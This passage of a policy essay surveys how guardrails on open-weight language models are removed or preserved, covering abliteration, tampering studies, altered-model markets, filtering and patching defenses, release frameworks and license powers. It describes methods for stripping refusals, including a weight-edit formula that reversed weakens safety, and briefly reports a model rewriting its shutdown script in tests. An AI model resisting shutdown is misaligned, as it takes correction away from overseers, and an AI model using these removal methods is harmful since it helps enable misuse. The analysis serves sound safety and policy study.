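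A small safety gap can also mean that the guardrail was weak before anyone altered the model. If the invented model had complied with 60% of dangerous requests before it was altered, its gap would be only 0.245. Counter-terrorism researchers found something similar in a 2026 pilot test of 27 models, two of them altered. The altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests for help with terrorism, but across all the models only 57% of answers were full refusals. Presenting a request as research, with its technical content unchanged, raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so with some models a person with a plausible cover story may not need an altered copy.

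### Tests on newer models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on deliberate removal. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 released models. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model and method, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. An automated judge rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74, including five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defenses against tampering or related attacks.

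The limit on lost ability matters because it is easy to produce a useless model that agrees to everything. When the researchers lifted the limit, some models looked very harmful by the judge's standard but had lost so much ability that they might have been little help to a criminal. Models altered within the limit were still competent.

These are worst-case results, and a person who made one attempt would often do less well. The study also focused on refusals rather than on models that had never learned the dangerous material, so it is not evidence that data filtering fails in the same way. The University of Waterloo's press release for the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, overstates a little in calling the models "leading", since none of the 21 had more than 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tested models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters,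 but even those are much smaller than the models that worry governments most.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is a better test of what happens with frontier models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, and delayed releasing the weights because of what it could do. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found the guardrails easy to bypass, also tested the model with them removed. Stokel-Walker reports that it then complied with every harmful request in the test. Removing the guardrails cost about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk's (2026) account of Anthropic's study.

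The researchers separately measured how well the model could attack software. One benchmark required complete exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) for known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On a second benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model completed none.

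A 12% success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can run the model again after a failure and needs only one working exploit. One of the researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own attention. Vonk reports that the model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. All of this took place in isolated test environments.

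The exploit tests and the compliance tests were separate, so they don't measure how often an altered copy would succeed in attacking a real target. The model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities probably survives guardrail removal, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing guardrails hardly affected what the Llama and Qwen models knew. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its estimate of the model's strength is consistent with CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

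### Altered copies for download and for sale

Stokel-Walker found that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two 2026 figures may cover different labels, so the difference between them is weak evidence of growth over the summer. The tenfold rise since 2024 is much too large to be explained by differences in labels. Michigan Public attributes it to abliteration, which let people without much time or expertise remove guardrails.

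These figures count uploads, and one altered model may be uploaded several times in different compressed versions. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reported millions of downloads of altered models. Orr is a founder of Alice, which sells AI security. We also can't tell from a download whether the person ran the model or what they asked it. Still, millions of downloads suggest that interest in altered models extends beyond a few specialists.

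The labels aren't a reliable guide to what a model will do either. One uploader offers an altered GLM-5.3 to people who accept certain conditions, and says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Others advertise their models for attacking computer systems. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for unauthorized access or for generating malicious code. It took down one such version of GLM-5.3 in October, but similar ones were still there in November. Because the rule depends on what a model is designed for, it doesn't necessarily cover a model that has only had its refusals removed.

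Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, but a hosted service removes that obstacle. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 25, 2026, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by the Italian firm noze. Six days later, a startup in Palo Alto began selling access to a version of the model without most of its guardrails. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the startup promotes this version for offensive security work that other models refuse. A spokesperson said the startup's models still will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

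Z.ai's license probably allowed a startup founded in 2025 to sell a version of the model with the refusals removed, without needing Z.ai's approval. The license requires a security review only for very large companies, and such a new startup is unlikely to be large enough. noze describes the rest of the license as close to the MIT license.

The startup also claims that its method leaves everything except refusal unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues found some support for this. Fine-tuning on harmful data usually made a model's answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in larger models, whereas abliteration did not materially affect them. But trivia is a narrow test. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes an experiment in which altered and unaltered versions of a Google Gemma model and a Qwen model made 21,600 predictions about whether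 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The unaltered models never refused this task, so any difference between the versions must have been a side effect of removing refusals.

Both altered models were more optimistic about share prices, with Gemma predicting a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and Qwen 7.4 points more often. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticized their own decisions. However, Gemma became less confident in its predictions, while Qwen became more confident. Someone who uses an altered model to check whether a company's network is secure might therefore get a more optimistic answer than the original would give, although the experiment covered only shares and two model families. Buyers should at least test an altered model on their own work before assuming that only its refusals have changed.

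### The case for altered models

Security testers have the most practical argument for removing guardrails. Companies pay them to break into systems and report the weaknesses, so their requests look much like a criminal's, and a guardrail that filters requests by their wording will sometimes block them. Wright reports that many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. The Palo Alto startup appears to be selling to these people. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3 but agree that its abilities can help defenders secure their systems.

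Safety researchers also need altered models. Measuring a safety gap requires removing the guardrails, and the findings on Llama, Qwen and GLM-5.3 all depended on doing so. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind *TamperBench*, called its results "sobering" but still considers released models essential to AI research and accountability. A blanket ban on altering released models would make it harder to discover when a developer's guardrails don't work.

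Others object to the guardrails themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing them, calls them censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removal just turns a model into "an answering machine". People who distribute such software point out that an altered model doesn't have to be used for harm. A novelist might want one for a crime story, or a nurse for frank answers about overdoses.

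Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove guardrails themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering altered models to everyone. This seems right, because the defenders' best arguments are about people with particular jobs. A security firm can alter its own copy for $1,200 or pay a service that knows who its customers are, so it doesn't need anonymous strangers to have the same model. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

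Vetted access can meet some of the need. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing, without releasing it publicly, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, the developer decides who gets in, so a small testing firm may be left out. Vetted access also doesn't help a firm whose clients forbid it to send their code to an outside server.

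An altered copy would make much more difference for a model with strong guardrails than for one with weak guardrails. When simple tricks already get past a model's guardrails most of the time, as with GLM-5.3, removing the guardrails mainly saves the user trouble. That trouble may still deter a casual user, and it is greater in a long automated attack, where one refusal can interrupt the whole sequence.

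### Evidence of harm

There is little public evidence that altered models have caused serious harm. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), observed that by October 6, six weeks after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in any form. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It also counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but six weeks is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators identify the model used.

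Some apparent evidence of harm shows only that a model is capable of it. The makers of one altered version of GLM-5.3 say that in testing it produced working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. They are promoting their product and don't claim that anyone has used it on a victim. Counter-terrorism researchers have recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help. Those cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the published totals don't separate altered models from guarded ones.

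Misuse of hosted models is much better documented, because the provider can see it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the malware, the group's AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

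These attackers caused serious harm with hosted models that had guardrails, so attackers don't need to remove guardrails to do serious harm. That weakens the claim that altered models are uniquely dangerous. But Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra guardrails against such use. A group that can't get help from those models has a reason to try an altered copy of GLM-5.3 instead.

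Anthropic could study the espionage group because the group's requests passed through the company's servers. A group that runs an altered model on its own machines leaves no such record with Z.ai or anyone else, so nobody could write a comparable report about it. Investigators would have to recover the model from those machines, find traces of it in the malware or persuade someone to talk. The lack of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a released model than for a hosted one.

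## Preventing and repairing guardrail failure

A developer that could build lasting guardrails, or repair them in copies other people hold, would have much less need to change a license after release. Developers and researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training models to resist tampering, and patching models that others have already fine-tuned. Filtering the data has the best record against people trying to remove a guardrail, though it works better for some dangers than others. Patches mostly help people who already want a safe model. The developer can also test what an altered copy could do before release, and withhold the weights if the results are bad.

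### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals is easy because the knowledge behind them is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model never learns that knowledge. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons filtered out. They used a list of telltale terms to flag documents, then a small AI classifier to select which of those to drop. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

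The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models with defenses added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. By comparison, ten examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2023 experiments. Refusals are easier to remove because the model already has the underlying knowledge, which an attacker would have to teach a filtered model.

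Filtering should also help when guardrails fail by accident. If an insurer fine-tunes a filtered model on claims letters and this weakens its refusals, the model may start answering questions about pathogens, but its answers will contain little useful information.

However, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information when it is supplied with the question, as a search tool might do. The attacker then has to find and recognize the right papers, which is hard for a novice but fairly easy for a trained biologist.

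The results also vary with the kind of danger. Filtering is better at keeping whole fields of knowledge out of a model than at preventing harmful behavior, and according to Casper and colleagues, it has not proved effective for narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's researchers found one filter ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why this filter failed where others succeeded. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A stricter filter could discard more harmless documents, and the one in *Deep Ignorance* already discarded many.

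Hacking may be the hardest case. Someone who repairs software needs to understand how an attacker would break it, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can remove the attacker's skills without also removing the defender's. This is a problem because people worry about GLM-5.3 mainly for its hacking ability. Alibaba and Tencent have both recently said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make the weights safer to release, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. If they succeed, the models may also become less useful to the security firms that rely on them.

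A developer has to filter the training data before training, may learn that the filtering failed only at the end of a long and expensive run, and might then have to start again. If a licensor discovers after release that its model contains too much knowledge of virology, it can offer a new model, but it can't add filtering to the copies people already have.

### Training a model to resist tampering

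Developers can instead modify the finished model to make its guardrails harder to remove through later fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described one such method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much of the guardrail remains, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack removes less of it. The researchers reported that the resulting guardrails survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

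Other researchers soon broke defenses of this type. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat a guardrail that had withstood its makers' own tests. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that trains a model against particular attacks. More recently, Hossain and colleagues got all five of the specially defended Llama models in *TamperBench* to comply with harmful requests.

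Unlearning, a related technique, is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored it. This is a serious weakness even without an attacker, because a licensee who fine-tunes the model on an ordinary dataset might undo the unlearning without knowing it had been done.

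Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any guardrail, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. Removing GLM-5.3's guardrails cost about $1,200. A method that raised the cost to a million dollars would be worth having because it would stop nearly every individual. But only one group would have to pay, because it could publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

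Two more ambitious ideas remain experimental. Researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules during the original training, so that the developer can withhold those modules at release, but they have shown this only at small scale. Others propose encrypting a model's parameters so that running or modifying it requires authorized decryption, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Encryption would come closest to giving the licensor of a released model the control that a provider has over a hosted one.

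### Patching a model that someone has fine-tuned

Han and Takahashi found that most public derivatives of a small Llama model were somewhat less safe than the original, and they built a patch to repair them. The patch, called the Safety Direction Adapter, requires neither further training nor knowledge of how the derivative was fine-tuned.

To make the patch, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record its internal activity at the end of each prompt. They subtract the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a direction, v, in which the model's activity shifts when a request is harmful. In the main version of the patch they do this separately for each layer. They then change certain matrices of weights, W, in the derivative:

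ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The term vᵀW isolates the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, and λ sets how much of it to add. If a layer contributes 10 units along v, the patch with a λ of 0.2 raises the contribution to 12. Abliteration can use the same formula with a minus sign and a λ of 1, which cuts the contribution to zero.

Making a patch for the small models took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor, and one patch serves every derivative of the same original model. Han and Takahashi tested the patches on derivatives of four models. The scores below are averages out of 100. A higher safety score means the model resisted more harmful requests, and a higher acceptance score means it refused fewer harmless ones.

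| Original model | Derivatives | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Acceptance: original | Acceptance: fine-tuned | Acceptance: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

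On derivatives of the smallest Llama model, the patch raised safety by 8.5 points, to above its level before fine-tuning. Two earlier repair methods raised it by less than six points on the same derivatives. In the largest model, however, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance by 7.6 points. A business whose assistant starts refusing ordinary customers' requests has a reason to remove the patch.

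The averages also obscure losses in three of the eight small Llama derivatives, which ended up worse overall when safety, resistance to cyber misuse, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability were weighted equally. For one of the three, the researchers turned the loss into a small gain by computing v with different harmless prompts. The method may therefore have room to improve, but a patch that suits one derivative can harm another.

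These scores call for more caution than usual. The three AI models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict, and found that relying on a single judge could make a gain in safety look like a loss. They drew the test prompts from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, and didn't test the patch against attackers who adapt to it.

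Even an excellent patch works only if the person running the model installs it. This patch is a small separate file that users can load or remove. An insurer that discovers its claims assistant has stopped refusing dangerous requests might welcome a free repair. Someone who deliberately made an uncensored model won't install it, and many careless users will never hear about it.

A patch gives the licensor something specific to ask for, because a licensee can apply it directly to an existing derivative. A corrected version of the original model isn't much use to that licensee, who would have to repeat the fine-tuning and might weaken the guardrail again. If a license let the licensor force an update, the licensor could require the patch, and a cooperative licensee could test the model before and after. Requiring a patch without first trying it on that particular derivative would be reckless,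 given the three derivatives that got worse after patching.

Publishing patches can also be risky. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse the sign of a patch and use it to weaken refusals, so they favor controlled, staged disclosure. The added danger seems small for a released model, because people who want to remove its refusals can already use the weights to find directions that weaken them. Restricting the patch might do more to keep it from the many small licensees who need it than from attackers.

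### Testing the worst copy before release

A developer can't count on repairing a model after release, so much depends on the decision to release it. Some critics of post-release license changes think the licensor should act only at this stage. The quality of the release decision is limited by how well the developer understands what other people could turn the model into.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made the kind of modified copy it was worried about. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges,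 in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other released models. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release.

Simulating an attack is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting the refusals. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests can only set a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, while a simulated attack gets closer to the upper bound. They recommend treating such attacks as a necessary step before release. They also recommend that developers try model merging, compression and direct edits to the weights, since people do all of these to released models.

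But the result is only an estimate of what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's team had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to reach o3's level is fairly reassuring about attacks in 2025. The estimate can't account for methods that people invent later, when the weights will still be available. Models are also getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

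Comparing a new model with those already available shows how much its release adds, and a model that only matches what people can already download adds little. But a series of small additions can amount to a large one, even if each release looks harmless next to the one before. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the trend across releases as well as each model.

### Zones and the staged release of GLM-5.3

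Developers still have to decide how to act on a test result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, sorts models into three zones.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both from the model and from the uncensored versions that people are likely to make from it. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as gradual release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a threshold beyond which the developer should treat the risk as unacceptable, and the developer suspends release.

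Tse and colleagues decide which zone a model belongs in by weighing where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do without its guardrails, and how well society could withstand the harm. Release widens the range of uses and exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once, so they argue that a released model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They measure capability by what a well-resourced team could fine-tune the model to do. On this view, a high refusal rate shouldn't move a model into the green zone unless the refusals would survive an attack.

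The framework gives no formula for combining the four factors into an overall judgment. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure has plenty of room to choose the convenient zone. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can't reverse the release, so the framework offers only responses by the wider ecosystem.

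Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel, though they don't assign it to a zone. Z.ai gave the model to security partners first, then opened the API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. It said it staged the release because of the risk of misuse.

Staged release lets the developer watch how people use the model while there is still time to change the guardrails or cancel the release. It also lets defenders look for flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai made its statement about the release on August 14, 2026, only eleven days before it published the weights. That may be enough time to find serious flaws, but large organizations often need longer to fix them.

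The stages also didn't leave the released model with strong guardrails, since simple techniques still got past them in tests by Fasano and colleagues. The framework's account of the release omits what the security partners found and whether Z.ai changed anything in response, and Z.ai had an interest in presenting its release as good practice. Staging improves the decision to release the weights only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel when early results are poor.

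### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The company says it remains committed to releasing weights, but it will now approve a model's hosted service and its weights separately. A model that is safe enough to offer online might therefore not have its weights released.

DeepSeek's policy sorts each model into one of three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek avoids a single overall ranking because a model with a mediocre average could still be the most dangerous available in one area.

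Level L1 is for models weaker in an area than the strongest released model, and DeepSeek can publish their weights under its standard procedures. L2 models match or beat the strongest released model but fall short of the leading hosted ones. For these, DeepSeek has to analyze how close the model comes to certain red lines and then meet three conditions. The journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes them in detail:

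- DeepSeek must apply its risk-reduction measures strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release.
- It must test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
- Its ethics committee must explicitly approve the release.

L3 models equal or exceed the leading hosted models in at least one area. DeepSeek won't publish their weights unless its analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines and it documents this finding internally.

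Testing models without guardrails matters because a downloaded copy would run without the provider's filters. In an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews.

But ChinaTechNews describes the guardrails that DeepSeek will remove as the external ones around its hosted service. The refusals trained into the weights would remain during such a test, although attackers can remove those too. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was harsher because it also removed the trained refusals. If DeepSeek only switches off the filters, it will learn how a downloaded copy behaves before anyone alters it, but not how it behaves afterward.

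The levels also depend on other companies' models. If a rival carelessly releases a dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the red-line analysis, even though it is as capable as before. And as hosted models improve, a model that would have been L3 in the spring could be L2 by the autumn. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little when people can already download a stronger one. But it also means that small increases in risk can add up without anyone assessing the total.

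DeepSeek relies on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. The policy requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. Every model's documentation must also give the reasons for publishing it, which outsiders will be able to read but often won't have the evidence to check.

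The policy's status is uncertain. 观察者网 noticed on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and based its report on copies that readers had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting a detail or reconsidering the whole policy.

Even if DeepSeek keeps every commitment in its policy, the policy provides few ways to respond to a guardrail that fails later. 程 reports that the company will monitor public reports and research about its released models and accept complaints through published channels, which could help it improve the next model. The policy also refers to license and acceptable-use terms that cover the dangers it lists, but DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT license, which forbids no uses and doesn't let DeepSeek require users to install a patch.

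## The powers licensors have reserved in their licenses

Some licensors have reserved more control over their released models than DeepSeek has under the MIT license. They can use most of these powers only if a licensee breaks a term of the license. A few powers apply even when the licensee isn't at fault, for example because of a defect in the model or a new law.

Guardrails can fail with or without misconduct by the user. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every copy of a released model, a hospital running an unmodified copy has not broken the license. A licensor that can act only against misconduct therefore has no power over the hospital, however dangerous the jailbreak is. A person who fine-tunes the same model to remove its refusals commits misconduct only if the license forbids it.

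### Permissive licenses

The MIT license has no clause on revocation. Under Apache 2.0, the copyright license is irrevocable, and a licensee who sues someone claiming that the licensed material infringes a patent loses only the patent license. Gagnon and colleagues argue that even a license without a termination clause must be revocable for breach, because it is an enforceable contract. That would help a licensor very little under the MIT license, because a person can remove all of a model's refusals without breaching it.

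Version 3 of the GPL, a stricter software license, requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. The license ends automatically if they break its terms, though they have a period to correct the violation. But it gives the licensor no power over someone who complies.

The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, holds that the freedoms in a license must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". Under that rule, a licensor may terminate a license for a user's misconduct but not for a defect in the software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't list irrevocability among its ten criteria, but one criterion bars discrimination against fields of endeavor. A developer that later banned medical uses of its model, for example, would no longer be offering it as open source.

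### The modifiable license

The proposal by Gagnon and colleagues breaks with this principle. A modifiable license, or M-license, is an ordinary open source license with an added clause and an M in front of its name, as in M-MIT or M-Apache 2.0. The clause lets the licensor require all licensees to do any of three things:

- update to a new version of the model
- accept new restrictions on how they use it
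- stop using it

A licensor that wants one of these powers has to reserve all of them. Requiring an update makes sense when the developer has a version that resists a newly discovered jailbreak. A new use restriction could help when a guardrail fails only in some conditions. For example, if a model's refusals were unreliable in Swahili, the developer could forbid using it for health advice in that language until it had a fix. Revocation is for cases with no good fix. Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyzes how people walk. They would consider revocation if there were too many ways to abuse the model, or if it contained "sleeper" behavior, meaning hidden malicious behavior that appears only after release.

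The licensor may use these powers only to address shortcomings of the model, prevent liability to itself, or prevent harm to society. The draft gives "a failure of applicable guardrails or model bias" as examples of a shortcoming. None of the three grounds requires misconduct, so even a careful licensee can lose its permission. The licensor must act in good faith, and the proposal sets other limits, such as equal treatment of all licensees.

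#### The wording on guardrail failure

The draft doesn't define a guardrail or explain which guardrails are "applicable". The shortcoming must also be one "of the contribution", meaning the material the licensor released. That clearly covers a jailbreak that works on the original model, but it is less clear whether it covers an insurer's derivative that lost its refusals during fine-tuning. The insurer could argue that the original worked and only its own copy is defective. The developer could answer that refusals which disappear after harmless fine-tuning were a shortcoming from the start. That argument is weaker if someone removed the refusals on purpose, since researchers were able to do this to every released model tested in the largest study of tampering.

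A developer that loses this argument may still be able to rely on another ground, since a derivative without refusals could harm society and might expose the developer to a lawsuit. The liability ground is particularly broad because it depends on the developer's legal position, so a new law or a dispute over training data could justify revocation even if every guardrail worked perfectly. The wording about guardrails therefore limits the developer less than it might seem to.

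The amount of proof required also varies between versions of the draft. M-MIT requires the licensor to act on "reasonably demonstrable assumptions". M-Apache 2.0 adds that the shortcoming itself must be reasonably demonstrable, so a developer would probably need test results showing that the guardrail fails. Under M-MIT, a well-founded belief might be enough.

The proposal also doesn't match its draft text. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that a licensor could require users to carry out an impact assessment before using the model. But the draft clause covers only stopping, updating and "use case restrictions", and such a requirement isn't obviously any of these. This could matter because a developer worried about fine-tuning might want to ask licensees to test their derivatives before it takes more drastic steps.

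#### Reasons for giving up irrevocable licenses

Gagnon and colleagues base their argument mainly on how little a developer knows at release. Pre-release tests cover a narrow range of uses, and the risk grows as people move away from the use the developer tested. Safety testing may not reveal sleeper behavior at all. The law can also change. For example, the original draft of the EU AI Act didn't specifically address open source software, but the version lawmakers adopted doesn't exempt it entirely.

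Gagnon and colleagues also compare a defective model to a software library with a known security hole. A company that knows about the hole and keeps distributing the old version is careless at best, and they think defects in AI models can be just as serious. The dangers are comparable, but a model is usually harder to update because a new version may behave differently on every task, whereas a security fix can leave the rest of a program working as before. They acknowledge that replacing a model takes substantial testing and fine-tuning, and want the licensor to allow time for it.

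Gagnon and colleagues accept that some businesses will avoid a model they might have to give up, but argue that companies increasingly design their products to run on several models, so they can switch. This answer works for a company that uses an unmodified model to summarize emails, but is less convincing for a hospital that has spent months fine-tuning a model and checking its answers. Gagnon and colleagues also suggest that M-licenses could lead to more releases, because some developers won't publish a model if they can never change the terms. That is plausible, but they give no example of such a developer.

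They hoped that each common open source license would gain an M version. None of the licenses from BigScience, NVIDIA, Google or Meta described below is an M-license, and none combines all three powers with guardrail failure as a ground for using them. But licensors had already tried parts of the idea, starting with a duty to update.

### The RAIL clause on updates

BigScience, the research collaboration that created the language model BLOOM, wrote a general-purpose RAIL for models that other developers could also use. The license from BigScience (2022) grants rights that are perpetual and irrevocable, but its seventh clause reserves some control over the model:

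- The licensor may restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise".
- It may update the model electronically and change the model's output through such updates.
- The licensee must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

Only the power to restrict use depends on misconduct. The other powers apply to everyone, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The license doesn't let the licensor add to the list of forbidden uses or withdraw permission from someone who complies with its terms. The clause also doesn't create any technical means of reaching a downloaded copy, which a licensor would need to restrict use remotely.

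The duty to use the latest version is the closest thing in a RAIL to a remedy for guardrail failure. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* explains that the drafters intended users to make reasonable efforts to move to a fixed version if a model had a critical failure that could cause unforeseen harm. But the clause doesn't include this condition, and some people in the AI community complained that users could read the clause as an obligation to pay for every update, even when the new version was worse.

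This worry was reasonable because a new version can refuse both dangerous and harmless requests more often, as happened when researchers patched derivatives of a large Qwen model. A business might then have to spend money to make its product less useful. The words "reasonable efforts" offer some protection, but a small company can't be sure what a court would consider reasonable.

A later version of the license, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty. BigCode, a project that builds models for writing code, planned to do the same in its own license. The drafters could have answered the complaint by keeping the duty for critical failures only. Deleting it left users free to stay on a version with a known and serious defect, as long as they don't use it for anything the license forbids. The M-license is better drafted in this respect because it lets the licensor require an update only on stated grounds.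 It is also harsher, since the licensee has to update, not just try to.

A licensor can also relax a RAIL's restrictions for a particular licensee. According to the RAIL Initiative, someone who has fixed a limitation in a model can ask the licensor for a separate license that permits a forbidden use. For example, a company that made a model reliable enough to interpret medical results could apply for permission to use it that way, though the licensor wouldn't have to agree.

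### Google's terms for Gemma

Google similarly required users of the first Gemma models, released in February 2024, to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, objected that avoiding updates is one of the main benefits of running a model yourself. An update can break prompts that a developer has carefully tested. He then found that other licenses had similar clauses.

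Google has since removed the duty. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to models older than Gemma 4, state only that Google may update Gemma from time to time, so users can keep the version they have.

The other powers in these terms mostly depend on misconduct. Google may terminate the agreement if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. Google may also restrict use remotely if it "reasonably believes" that the use violates the agreement. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the RAIL clause, which requires an actual violation of the license.

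Google's terms forbid the uses listed in a separate policy, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which opens by reserving the right to update that list. If a guardrail against some kind of request proved unreliable, Google could add the corresponding use to the list, even without any misconduct. The M-license would also let a licensor add use restrictions, but Gagnon and colleagues would limit the licensor to certain grounds, while Google named none. A change to the list might not bind someone who downloaded a model under the earlier version.

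### Bans on removing guardrails

BigScience's license doesn't forbid people to remove a model's guardrails, but Meta and NVIDIA have both written terms that do.

#### Meta's ban on intentional removal

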